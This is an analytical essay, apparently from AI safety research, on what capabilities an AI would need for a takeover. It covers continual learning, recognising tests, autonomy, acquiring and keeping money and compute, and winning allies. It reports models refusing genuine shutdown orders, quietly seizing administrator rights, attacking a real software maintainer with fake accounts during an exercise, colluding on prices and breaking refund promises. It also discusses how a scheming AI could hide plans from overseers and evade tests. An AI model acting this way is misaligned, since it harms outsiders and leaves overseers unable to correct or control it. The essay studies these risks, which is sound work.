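*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

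To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, gained 25.4%, while the same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with a notepad, and 20.2% with a retrieval system. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% and cost over three times as much as keeping the full history.

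Agents often kept early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong. The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and at mapping which radio channels were in use, but it hardly improved at poker, where it could have learned its opponents' strategies. Not learning how opponents behave is the more serious failure for an AI seeking power.

Each sequence had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything in context. Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

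*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. An assignment might require the agent to reuse a list of software faults it compiled earlier. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it got feedback and a second try after a failure.

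This sounds like poor learning, but the scores can't establish that. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, regardless of experience, would finish

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of the ladders and pass about 46% of all levels, which is almost exactly what happened. Later levels have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate might conceal some learning. The missing comparison is the same agent with its memory wiped before each new job. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in physical settings, has a control of this kind: agents attempt 100 advanced tasks either cold or after practising two related basic ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to AI research itself, by measuring how an agent's earlier projects affect its later ones.

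The software around a model also affects its performance. The same six models averaged 28.2% in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. It may therefore be possible to improve how agents store and reuse experience without changing the models.

Even perfect memory might not help as much as Patel expects. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a banking test in which an agent serves a simulated customer without the bank's rules in its instructions. The leading models succeed about 25% of the time. When testers add the necessary documents to the instructions, the best models still reach only about 40%. So most of the failures had causes other than not knowing the rules, although experience might also teach an agent things the documents leave out.

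### A robot that practises

The clearest case of a system improving by changing its weights comes from robotics. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence, which later made π0.7. The robot attempts a task many times while people record whether it succeeded, and sometimes a person takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second model learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing, and an action counts as good if it leaves the robot better placed than predicted. The company then retrains the robot model on all the attempts, with the actions labelled good or bad, and prompts it for good ones.

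The robots' output per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no human corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. In another experiment, the robot kept folding a shirt with its collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. A robot running the model also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

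This is real improvement from experience, but people still had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and set up the next one. To help prevent the model from drifting, Amin and colleagues went back to the original pretrained version each round and retrained it on the growing set of recordings. Only the recordings carried the experience from one round to the next. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a faster method for a single difficult step, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. It needs only hours or even minutes of practice and could run while the robot is at work.

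### Pooled experience

Unlike people, robots can copy what they learn directly to one another. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* describes a fleet of robots that send data from their attempts, including those in which people intervened, to a common store. This data is used to train one general model, which goes back to the whole fleet. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from a partner company, Weave, to its π0.6 model's general training, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

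Copies of an AI could make up for very inefficient learning by sharing what they learn. If each copy learned only a thousandth as much as a person from an hour of work, 100,000 copies could together still learn in a week what would take one person about two years.

Patel accepts this, and it makes him more excited about the long run. He thinks AIs that learned on the job and pooled what they learned would in effect be learning every job in the world at once, and might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. He disagrees with others mainly about when this will happen. In 2025, he gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

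Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that he would put even odds on this happening by the end of 2028, because AI systems that automate AI research would find the necessary methods sooner. *AI 2027* begins with a cruder method, in which developers retrain their models every week, and later every day, on data that includes the models' recent work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another reply that this needn't be very different from how people learn, which is by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Current AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thinks that for most useful tasks, something other than learning on the job is holding AI back, which fits the banking result.

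In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that developers' heavy spending on teaching models to use a web browser or Excel is evidence against fast progress, because it would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things for themselves. But teaching a model Excel once, for millions of users, might be sensible even if it could learn on the job. Patel also expects human-level learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive gradually, so that the first company to make progress doesn't gain a large lead. If he's right, this ability is unlikely to give one AI a decisive strategic advantage by itself.

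Pooling works best for knowledge that many copies can use. A hundred thousand copies that negotiate with suppliers could learn a great deal about negotiation, but only the few that deal with one particular supplier learn what she is like. Notes can pass on some of this local knowledge, since much of it consists of facts. The hardest knowledge to replace is both local and difficult to write down, such as a sense that a normally talkative colleague has gone quiet for a reason. Pooling also spreads errors, since every copy may act on a false belief that one copy records in a shared file.

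### What an AI would have to learn during the attempt

Much of what an AI would need in a bid for power is general, so it could arrive knowing it.

| What the AI needs to know | When it could learn it | Would notes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Common kinds of flaw in software | Beforehand | Not needed |
| How one organisation's network is laid out | During the attempt | Yes |
| How people usually respond to offers and threats | Beforehand | Not needed |
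| Whether a particular official is wavering | During the attempt | Partly |
| How a newly invented device behaves | During the attempt, by experiment | Mostly, if instruments can measure it |
| How opponents have changed their defences | During the attempt, repeatedly | Yes, if the AI discards old beliefs |

How much learning on the job matters to an AI takeover depends on how long the attempt lasts and whether it is secret. If the attempt takes a few days, everything the AI needs to remember might fit in its input or in a modest set of notes. In a gradual takeover, the AI's employers would want it to know their business, so they would pay for the memory systems and retraining themselves.

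A secret plan that takes months is much harder to carry out. The AI would need to remember whom it had recruited and what it had told them, but its overseers could read any notes it kept in ordinary language. It couldn't ask its developer to retrain it on experience it was hiding, and each round of retraining for other purposes might change the goal behind the plan. An AI that had copied itself to computers it controlled could retrain itself in private, if it had enough computing power and could avoid catastrophic forgetting.

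## Knowing its own situation and acting without instruction

Situational awareness is a system's ability to know facts about itself and its circumstances, and to act on them. For example, an AI that kept a secret plan out of its notes would have to know that somebody read them. It would also benefit from knowing who its overseers were, what they recorded, and whether its task was real or a test.

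Uuk and colleagues divide situational awareness into self-knowledge, inference and action. A model with self-knowledge knows that it is a language model, who made it and roughly what it can do. Inference lets it work out things nobody told it, for example that a bank customer with a suspiciously tidy history was probably made up by a tester. Action means using what it knows, perhaps by treating that customer more carefully than it would treat a real one.

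Bostrom's covert phase depends on the AI knowing its own situation, because it can't hide its abilities unless it knows that it has them and that people are watching. He probably left this knowledge off his list because he started from a superintelligence, which he could expect to work out its situation. It also fits badly with his standard of outdoing the rest of civilisation, because the developers already know which company owns the AI's servers and which sessions are tests.

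More intelligence can't always make up for this difference in information. If a tester replayed a real session word for word, even a superintelligence would have no evidence that it was being tested until it did something the recording didn't cover.

A plotting AI would need to recognise tests very reliably. Suppose that a developer runs 100 tests, and that the AI misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use. If it makes that mistake 5% of the time, its chance of getting through all 100 is

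0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If it makes the mistake only 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 90%. It could also misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, but then it would pass up many real opportunities.

### How researchers measure it

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early attempt at a broad test, in 2024. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), it covers several kinds of self-knowledge, including whether a model can recognise when it is being tested. Models of the time already did this occasionally. Claude 3 Opus, for example, remarked unprompted that a search exercise might be a test. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often tell the purpose of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

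Much of the research since then has been about models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that if models can do this, dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The simplest way to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested is to ask it. Researchers also search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but they have to decide what counts. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "simulated environment" and errs toward false alarms rather than misses, so it will tend to give higher estimates of awareness than a stricter guide would.

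A model may also detect a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined six models with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell test prompts from real ones by the model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe at each model's best layer would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that they use it.

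Bigger models are better at recognising when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew with size according to a power law in several families of open models, though the growth must eventually level off because a model can't recognise more than 100% of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that smaller models go by the format of a prompt, while larger ones respond to its context. That would make tests harder to disguise from larger models, since a tester can fairly easily rewrite an exam question as a chat message, but inventing a company with a believable history is much more work.

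It is less clear how recognising a test changes what models do. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, and other evidence that models, especially large ones, are more deceptive when a prompt looks like a benchmark. The second result is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only when watched. Perhaps some models treat an artificial scenario as a story in which deception is part of their role.

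### Self-knowledge or memorised text

A model that correctly says who made it may just be repeating a sentence from its training, as a small child can recite an address without being able to find the house. Tests of whether models can tell they are being tested have the same problem, since a model that recognises a benchmark it has read online might not recognise a new test.

This confound is a large part of why Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for situational awareness "weakly implausible". They also relied on Phuong and colleagues' *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, which tests whether a model can work out facts about its deployment and use them. Phuong and colleagues regard this ability as a prerequisite for scheming, or knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal the developer doesn't share. They argue that a model that fails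 their tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully. That was a reasonable argument for the Gemini models of 2025, but it has to be made again for every new model.

A good way around the confound is to ask about something that no training text could contain. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. AISI reported that, despite its initial precautions, the agent named the organisation, inferred the identity of one of its staff and reconstructed part of its research timeline. AISI doesn't seem to have treated this as a formal test of situational awareness, but it's better evidence of inference than a quiz would be, because the agent can't have memorised who was running that session.

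### The AI Security Institute's July test

Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real harm resulted.

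Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI at first couldn't tell how far the model believed this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find the answer in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's analysis from October. They condensed Mythos 5's work, up to just before it submitted the code, into a summary, as long-running agents routinely do. They made up to 16 edits to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

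Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when Järviniemi and colleagues separately asked it about the same situation, it needed only about four edits to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Telling the model not to attack worked much better than the facts did. When the summary also included that instruction, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still high given an explicit prohibition.

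Part of the failure was poor inference. While working, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake world, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. This looks like another side of the problem of memorised text, since a model whose sense of the present comes from old documents may find the real present implausible.

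All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, though they have no direct evidence about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. In other runs the model didn't consider the question at all. Across the models they tested, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

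They then built 100 simulated exercises to see whether other models behaved in the same way:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
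| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was usually right that the results were fake, so its 32% figure may be a poor guide to what it would do to real people, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The newer Claude models had low figures, but they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model ran out of room in 153 of 200 runs before reaching the turn limit.

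A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal day-to-day use. Suppose a model makes them in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real sessions, and one session in 100 is a test. In 10,000 sessions, the statement would be true 24 times and false about 75 times.

This kind of mistake handicaps an AI that is seeking power, because an AI that takes its victims for fictional characters has no reason to hide from them. AISI caught the July incident within its own systems after its security team noticed unusual data transfers. But the mistake also removes a reason for restraint, so an AI could do serious harm without wanting power or knowing that the harm was real.

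### Ability and permission

Mythos 5 was given its goal, but nobody told it to attack outsiders. It chose its own means and, as far as Järviniemi and colleagues can tell, was still trying to finish the exercise. People often call this autonomy, a word that covers both a system's ability to work without guidance and its permission to do so.

How capable a model is doesn't determine how freely it can act. A capable model may have to wait for approval at every step, while a careless company may give an incompetent one control of its servers.

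METR's time horizons measure something close to the ability, since the agents get no help. Permission is harder to measure, and workplace figures tend to mix it with ability. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That could mean that the AI would have got most of these changes wrong on its own, or that engineers guided it out of habit or because company rules required it. To find out, Google would have to leave a random sample of changes unguided and count how many turned out well.

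The figure does limit how much faster the work can go. If the other 12% of changes took no human time, and the 88% took as much as before, the same engineers could get through

1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14

times as many changes. People probably spend less time on each of the 88% than they used to, so the real gain could be much larger. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research from end to end. A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He may have meant something weaker than Bostrom did, because the article describes AI systems that help scientists to build their successors, which is compatible with people being involved in 88%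 of changes. I would be wrong to treat an interview as a measurement in any case, and the safety report is the better evidence.

An AI can gain power because people allow it to. Uuk and colleagues, following the first International AI Safety Report, distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions until they can no longer supervise them. Competition and trust drive passive loss of control, which might not require the AI to have any situational awareness.

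People can also grant access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests. The models misunderstood their situation because they had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, when a configuration error had put them online.

### Does either come with general ability?

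The ability to work without guidance mostly seems to improve along with other abilities, so it's a weak candidate for a separate bottleneck. Situational awareness is harder to judge. The power law for model size and the rise in simulation awareness from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra both suggest that it comes with general ability.

Mythos 5 is the best evidence on the other side. It gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so whatever made it better at hacking didn't make it better at judging where it was. Still, it usually answered correctly when the summary contained enough evidence and someone asked whether a real person would be harmed. Because it had the ability and didn't use it, the failure looks more like a propensity that training produced. Different training might remove it, and an AI with a strong reason to care whether its surroundings were real might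 not have it.

Developers may be able to keep some of the advantage. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that researchers can use probes to both detect and manipulate a model's awareness that it is being tested. An AI might not notice that someone had made it less suspicious.

Permission isn't an ability, so becoming more capable doesn't directly give an AI more of it. A more capable AI is more useful, which gives people a reason to let it do more, but it can also frighten them into restricting it. Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests until AISI ended the practice after the July incident.

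## Getting and keeping money and computing power

AISI gave its test agents internet access and could take it away. An AI with its own money and computers would be much harder to cut off, so some of the newer lists include earning or seizing them as a capability. Bostrom instead treated money and computers as things an AI could get with its other skills.

The classic lists of AI superpowers explain well how an AI could get resources, but they explain poorly how it could keep them. To hold money, an AI needs an account or wallet that it controls. A programmer with no passport or bank account can do a client's work perfectly and still have trouble collecting the fee. To hold computing power, an AI needs machines that stay switched on. It also has to defend its money and machines against thieves, creditors and governments.

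### Freelance work

The best evidence on whether AI can earn money comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its work with what the professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

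The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Anthropic's November figures were 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

An agent that lived off its work would also need to earn more than it spent. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. If an agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, its expected income per attempt is its success rate times $600. The testers also capped what each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough comparison:

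| Agent | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at release | 2.5% | $15 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

Most attempts cost less than their spending caps, so by mid-2026 the leading agents may have been close to breaking even. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the expected income is $248 per attempt, which would leave a profit of almost $100 even if each attempt cost the full $150 that Fable 5 could spend.

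The assumption about cheap and expensive projects matters a lot because the average price is three times the median, so a few large projects account for much of the money. If Fable 5.2 succeeded mostly at $200 projects, it would earn only about $83 per attempt. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer, unlike in METR's software tasks. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Clients pay for human hours, so an AI could look for jobs that take people a long time but are easy for it.

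An agent would have to find those jobs first, which the index doesn't test. The index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and the agent starts with a finished brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue that the tasks in the index and two other tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession.

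Real clients also leave reviews, and a freelancer who failed almost six times in ten wouldn't get many more jobs. An agent could protect its reputation by handing in only its good work, but it would need to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tried it on Opus 4.8's projects. The judge approved 18.8% of them, while people approved 8.3%. An agent that relied on such a judge would disappoint more than half the clients it delivered to, compared with about 92% if it handed in everything.

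### Running a shop

Tests of AI-run businesses include work that the freelance index omits, such as finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the same job finished with $844.

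Some runs went much worse than the average. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. In one run, a model decided that it had closed the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Buying crisps for $1 and selling them for $2 is a simple task, and the models failed at it because they lost track of what was going on. That looks more like poor reliability than a lack of business ability.

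Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000, the best result at the time, though Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make roughly $63,000. Its methods included agreeing on prices with competing machines and promising a customer a refund that it never paid. A real shopkeeper who did this could lose the money in court.

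In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also began Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small but real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. In a second phase, with newer models and better software for tracking costs, the business had far fewer loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Even then, the AI was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

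The newest of these results is many months old, and models have improved a lot since. The real shop was also an easy case in some respects, because people restocked the shelves and a company backed the business. Its results still support Bostrom's view that the ability to earn money comes from general skills, because the general improvements that helped models with other long tasks seem to have helped them run a shop too.

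### The cost of running an agent

If an agent had to pay for its own thinking, it would pay by the token, the unit AI companies charge for. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Agents also reread their earlier work at every step. Storing text for reuse costs $10 per million tokens, and each rereading costs $0.20 per million, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

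If the agent writes 1 million tokens a day, stores 4 million new ones and rereads 100 million, its daily bill is

1 × $40 + 4 × $10 + 100 × $0.20 = $100

or about $3,000 a month. Opus 4.6's simulated vending profit comes to roughly $20 a day, which would cover a fifth of that. Freelancing looks much better. At $248 per attempt, Fable 5.2 would need to attempt one project every two and a half days, provided that clients kept coming and paid on time.

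The agent would also have to avoid spending too much on reasoning. Fable 5.2 can work at several levels of effort, and Franzen reports that a task in one coding test cost $6.72 on average at the "High" setting and $44.70 at "Max". Max scored worse than a cheaper setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its own maximum setting it averaged $12.82 per task, nearly twice as much as Fable 5.2 at High, for about the same score.

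An agent that buys tokens from Anthropic is still Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic can close the account. To be independent, the agent would need a copy of its own weights and rented hardware to run them on. Hardware costs the same whether or not there is any work to do. If a copy needed eight chips at $3 an hour each, for example, the rent would be

8 × $3 × 24 = $576 a day

which is the expected income from 2.3 freelance projects. One such server can usually serve many copies of a model at once, so the cost per copy would fall quickly if the agent had enough work for them all. It would then be short of clients rather than computing power.

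### Setting up elsewhere

Replication tests measure whether an AI could move to new machines and keep itself running there. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights, installing the copy and keeping it online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

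The models of early 2025 could rent machines from cloud companies and get model weights out past simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that banks and other financial firms require, and with building a setup that would last. So even for these models, earning money was not the only bottleneck. They also had trouble qualifying to hold accounts and defending what they already had.

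Some other demonstrations leave out the hard parts. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open models had made working copies of themselves, one in five out of ten trials and the other in nine. But anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the models didn't have to steal them, and they didn't have to pay for computing power. More recently, a project called Conway has let agents earn cryptocurrency and spend it on keeping themselves running. That is closer to self-support, though the agents have people's permission and nobody is trying to shut them down.

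### Whose name is on the account

The law generally treats an AI system as somebody's tool or property, so the system can't own a server or sign a lease in its own name. It can get around this, but every method leaves someone able to take the resources away.

| Where the AI keeps its resources | Advantage | Who could take them |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Opens with a secret key, without proof of identity | Anyone who gets the key; exchanges can refuse to convert the money |
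| A person's bank account | Looks ordinary | The person, the bank or a court |
| A company with human directors | Can sign leases and hire staff | The directors, tax officials or a court |
| The developer's data centre | Far larger than anything the AI could rent unnoticed | The developer |

Thieves and spies face similar problems, and many of them manage. An AI good at hacking could use stolen identities, and one good at persuasion could find a human partner to hold the account. At the scale of a few thousand dollars a month, the superpowers on Bostrom's list are probably enough to overcome the lack of legal title.

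Spreading resources around makes them safer in one way and riskier in another. Suppose an AI has accounts with five cloud companies, and each has a 50% chance of closing its account in a given month. The chance of losing all five is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

if the companies act independently. But suppose each account also has a 10% chance of starting an investigation that leads to the other four. The chance of at least one such investigation is

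1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

so the AI would be more likely to lose everything than if it had a single account at the same 10% risk of investigation and few closures. An AI with plenty of money could replace closed accounts, but it would have to do so under new names each time.

States are a more serious obstacle, because they can take resources even from owners with perfect legal title. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and later broke up his oil company, Yukos, over tax claims. His business skill didn't prevent this. Bostrom's superpower of economic productivity means out-earning the rest of the world, and any government would notice an AI that did so. An AI might have some governments on its side, but that would depend on alliances rather than earnings.

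A government can also cut off access to the AI itself. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5's early score of 16.1% on the freelance index covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testers could finish. Any agent earning its living on Fable 5 at that moment would have lost both the model it ran on and its income.

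### Using what belongs to someone else

An AI can use computers it doesn't own. Companies increasingly let agents administer their servers, and such an agent could quietly give itself more access or computing power than its work required. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how often models do this without being asked. It tests propensity, whereas the freelance index and RepliBench test capability.

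Researchers put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of a sealed-off Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through ten maintenance tasks in a single conversation. Every task had an honest solution, but taking extra power could make it easier. For instance, when asked to create a user who could only read log files, an overreaching model would also give itself unrestricted administrator rights.

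Azarm and colleagues tested the model under four conditions: a warning that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that they would review its work for shortcuts, both messages, or neither. They did ten runs in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.8% of the total, and human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before the correction, the judge's average rate for acquiring resources specifically was 0.87%. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged seven tasks with the threat alone and 14 with neither message, but these counts are too small to establish that the threat reduced power-seeking.

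The rates are low, but they probably overstate how often some models sought power, and they may miss other cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started on the next task in its queue before anyone had assigned it, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. It was also the judge, including of its own runs. The judge could spot blatant power-seeking, since it flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues had ordered a model to seek power. But people checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, and the rest could include subtler cases.

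The tasks were also short, and the computer held little worth taking. Models that needed 16 to 20 turns to finish a task sought power 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those that finished within five. If difficulty causes the increase, agents with harder jobs and real budgets might overreach more often. All seven models are older than Fable 5.2, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

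More strikingly, the models often refused to give control back. Partway through some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert that told the model to abandon its task, with the correct code to prove it was genuine. Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these orders, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, with some justification. Opus 4.6 suspected that an impostor had stolen the code, and a careful human administrator might have had the same worry. But refusing would also have kept the server from a real owner who urgently needed it back.

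## Winning human allies and making promises they can trust

An AI that refuses to give back a server can keep it only until somebody cuts the power. Its hold would be much more secure if people with some authority wanted the server left on. Bostrom's list covers part of what it takes to win such people over. His superpower of social manipulation includes "getting support", as Grace put it in *Superintelligence 8*, and an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would have a great advantage in winning allies.

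Building a coalition takes more than persuading people to change an opinion or do something once, because its members have to stay together for months while they take risks, hear counter-arguments and get better offers from opponents. An AI would have to find people whose interests fit its own, agree on what each side gives and gets, and keep them loyal when circumstances change. Many people who are excellent at selling couldn't keep allies loyal in this way.

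### How well AI persuades

Researchers have tested persuasion far more than loyalty. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, 900 participants talked with either GPT-4 or a human persuader. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about the participant. Its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of a human persuader without that information.

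Other results were less impressive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the research and found that language models were on average as persuasive as people. But about 76% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular conversation.

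Newer models have since out-persuaded human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from 132 crowd workers to elite debaters, some of whom came back for a second study after about eight hours of coaching.

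However, persuasiveness may not simply come with general ability. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also covers an experiment with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which a model's final stage of training and its instructions affected its persuasiveness far more than its size did. An AI that was good at everything else might need specific training to be a great persuader, though developers could provide that training fairly cheaply.

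Participants in these experiments gave up nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 50, but someone who hides an AI's servers under their own name could go to prison. The participants also didn't have a friend or a police officer telling them the opposite the next day.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was an earlier and in some ways better test of coalition-building. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and only self-interest makes them keep their agreements. Across 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. So even a system primitive by today's standards could bargain for allies. But the stakes were low, because a player whom Cicero betrayed lost only a game.

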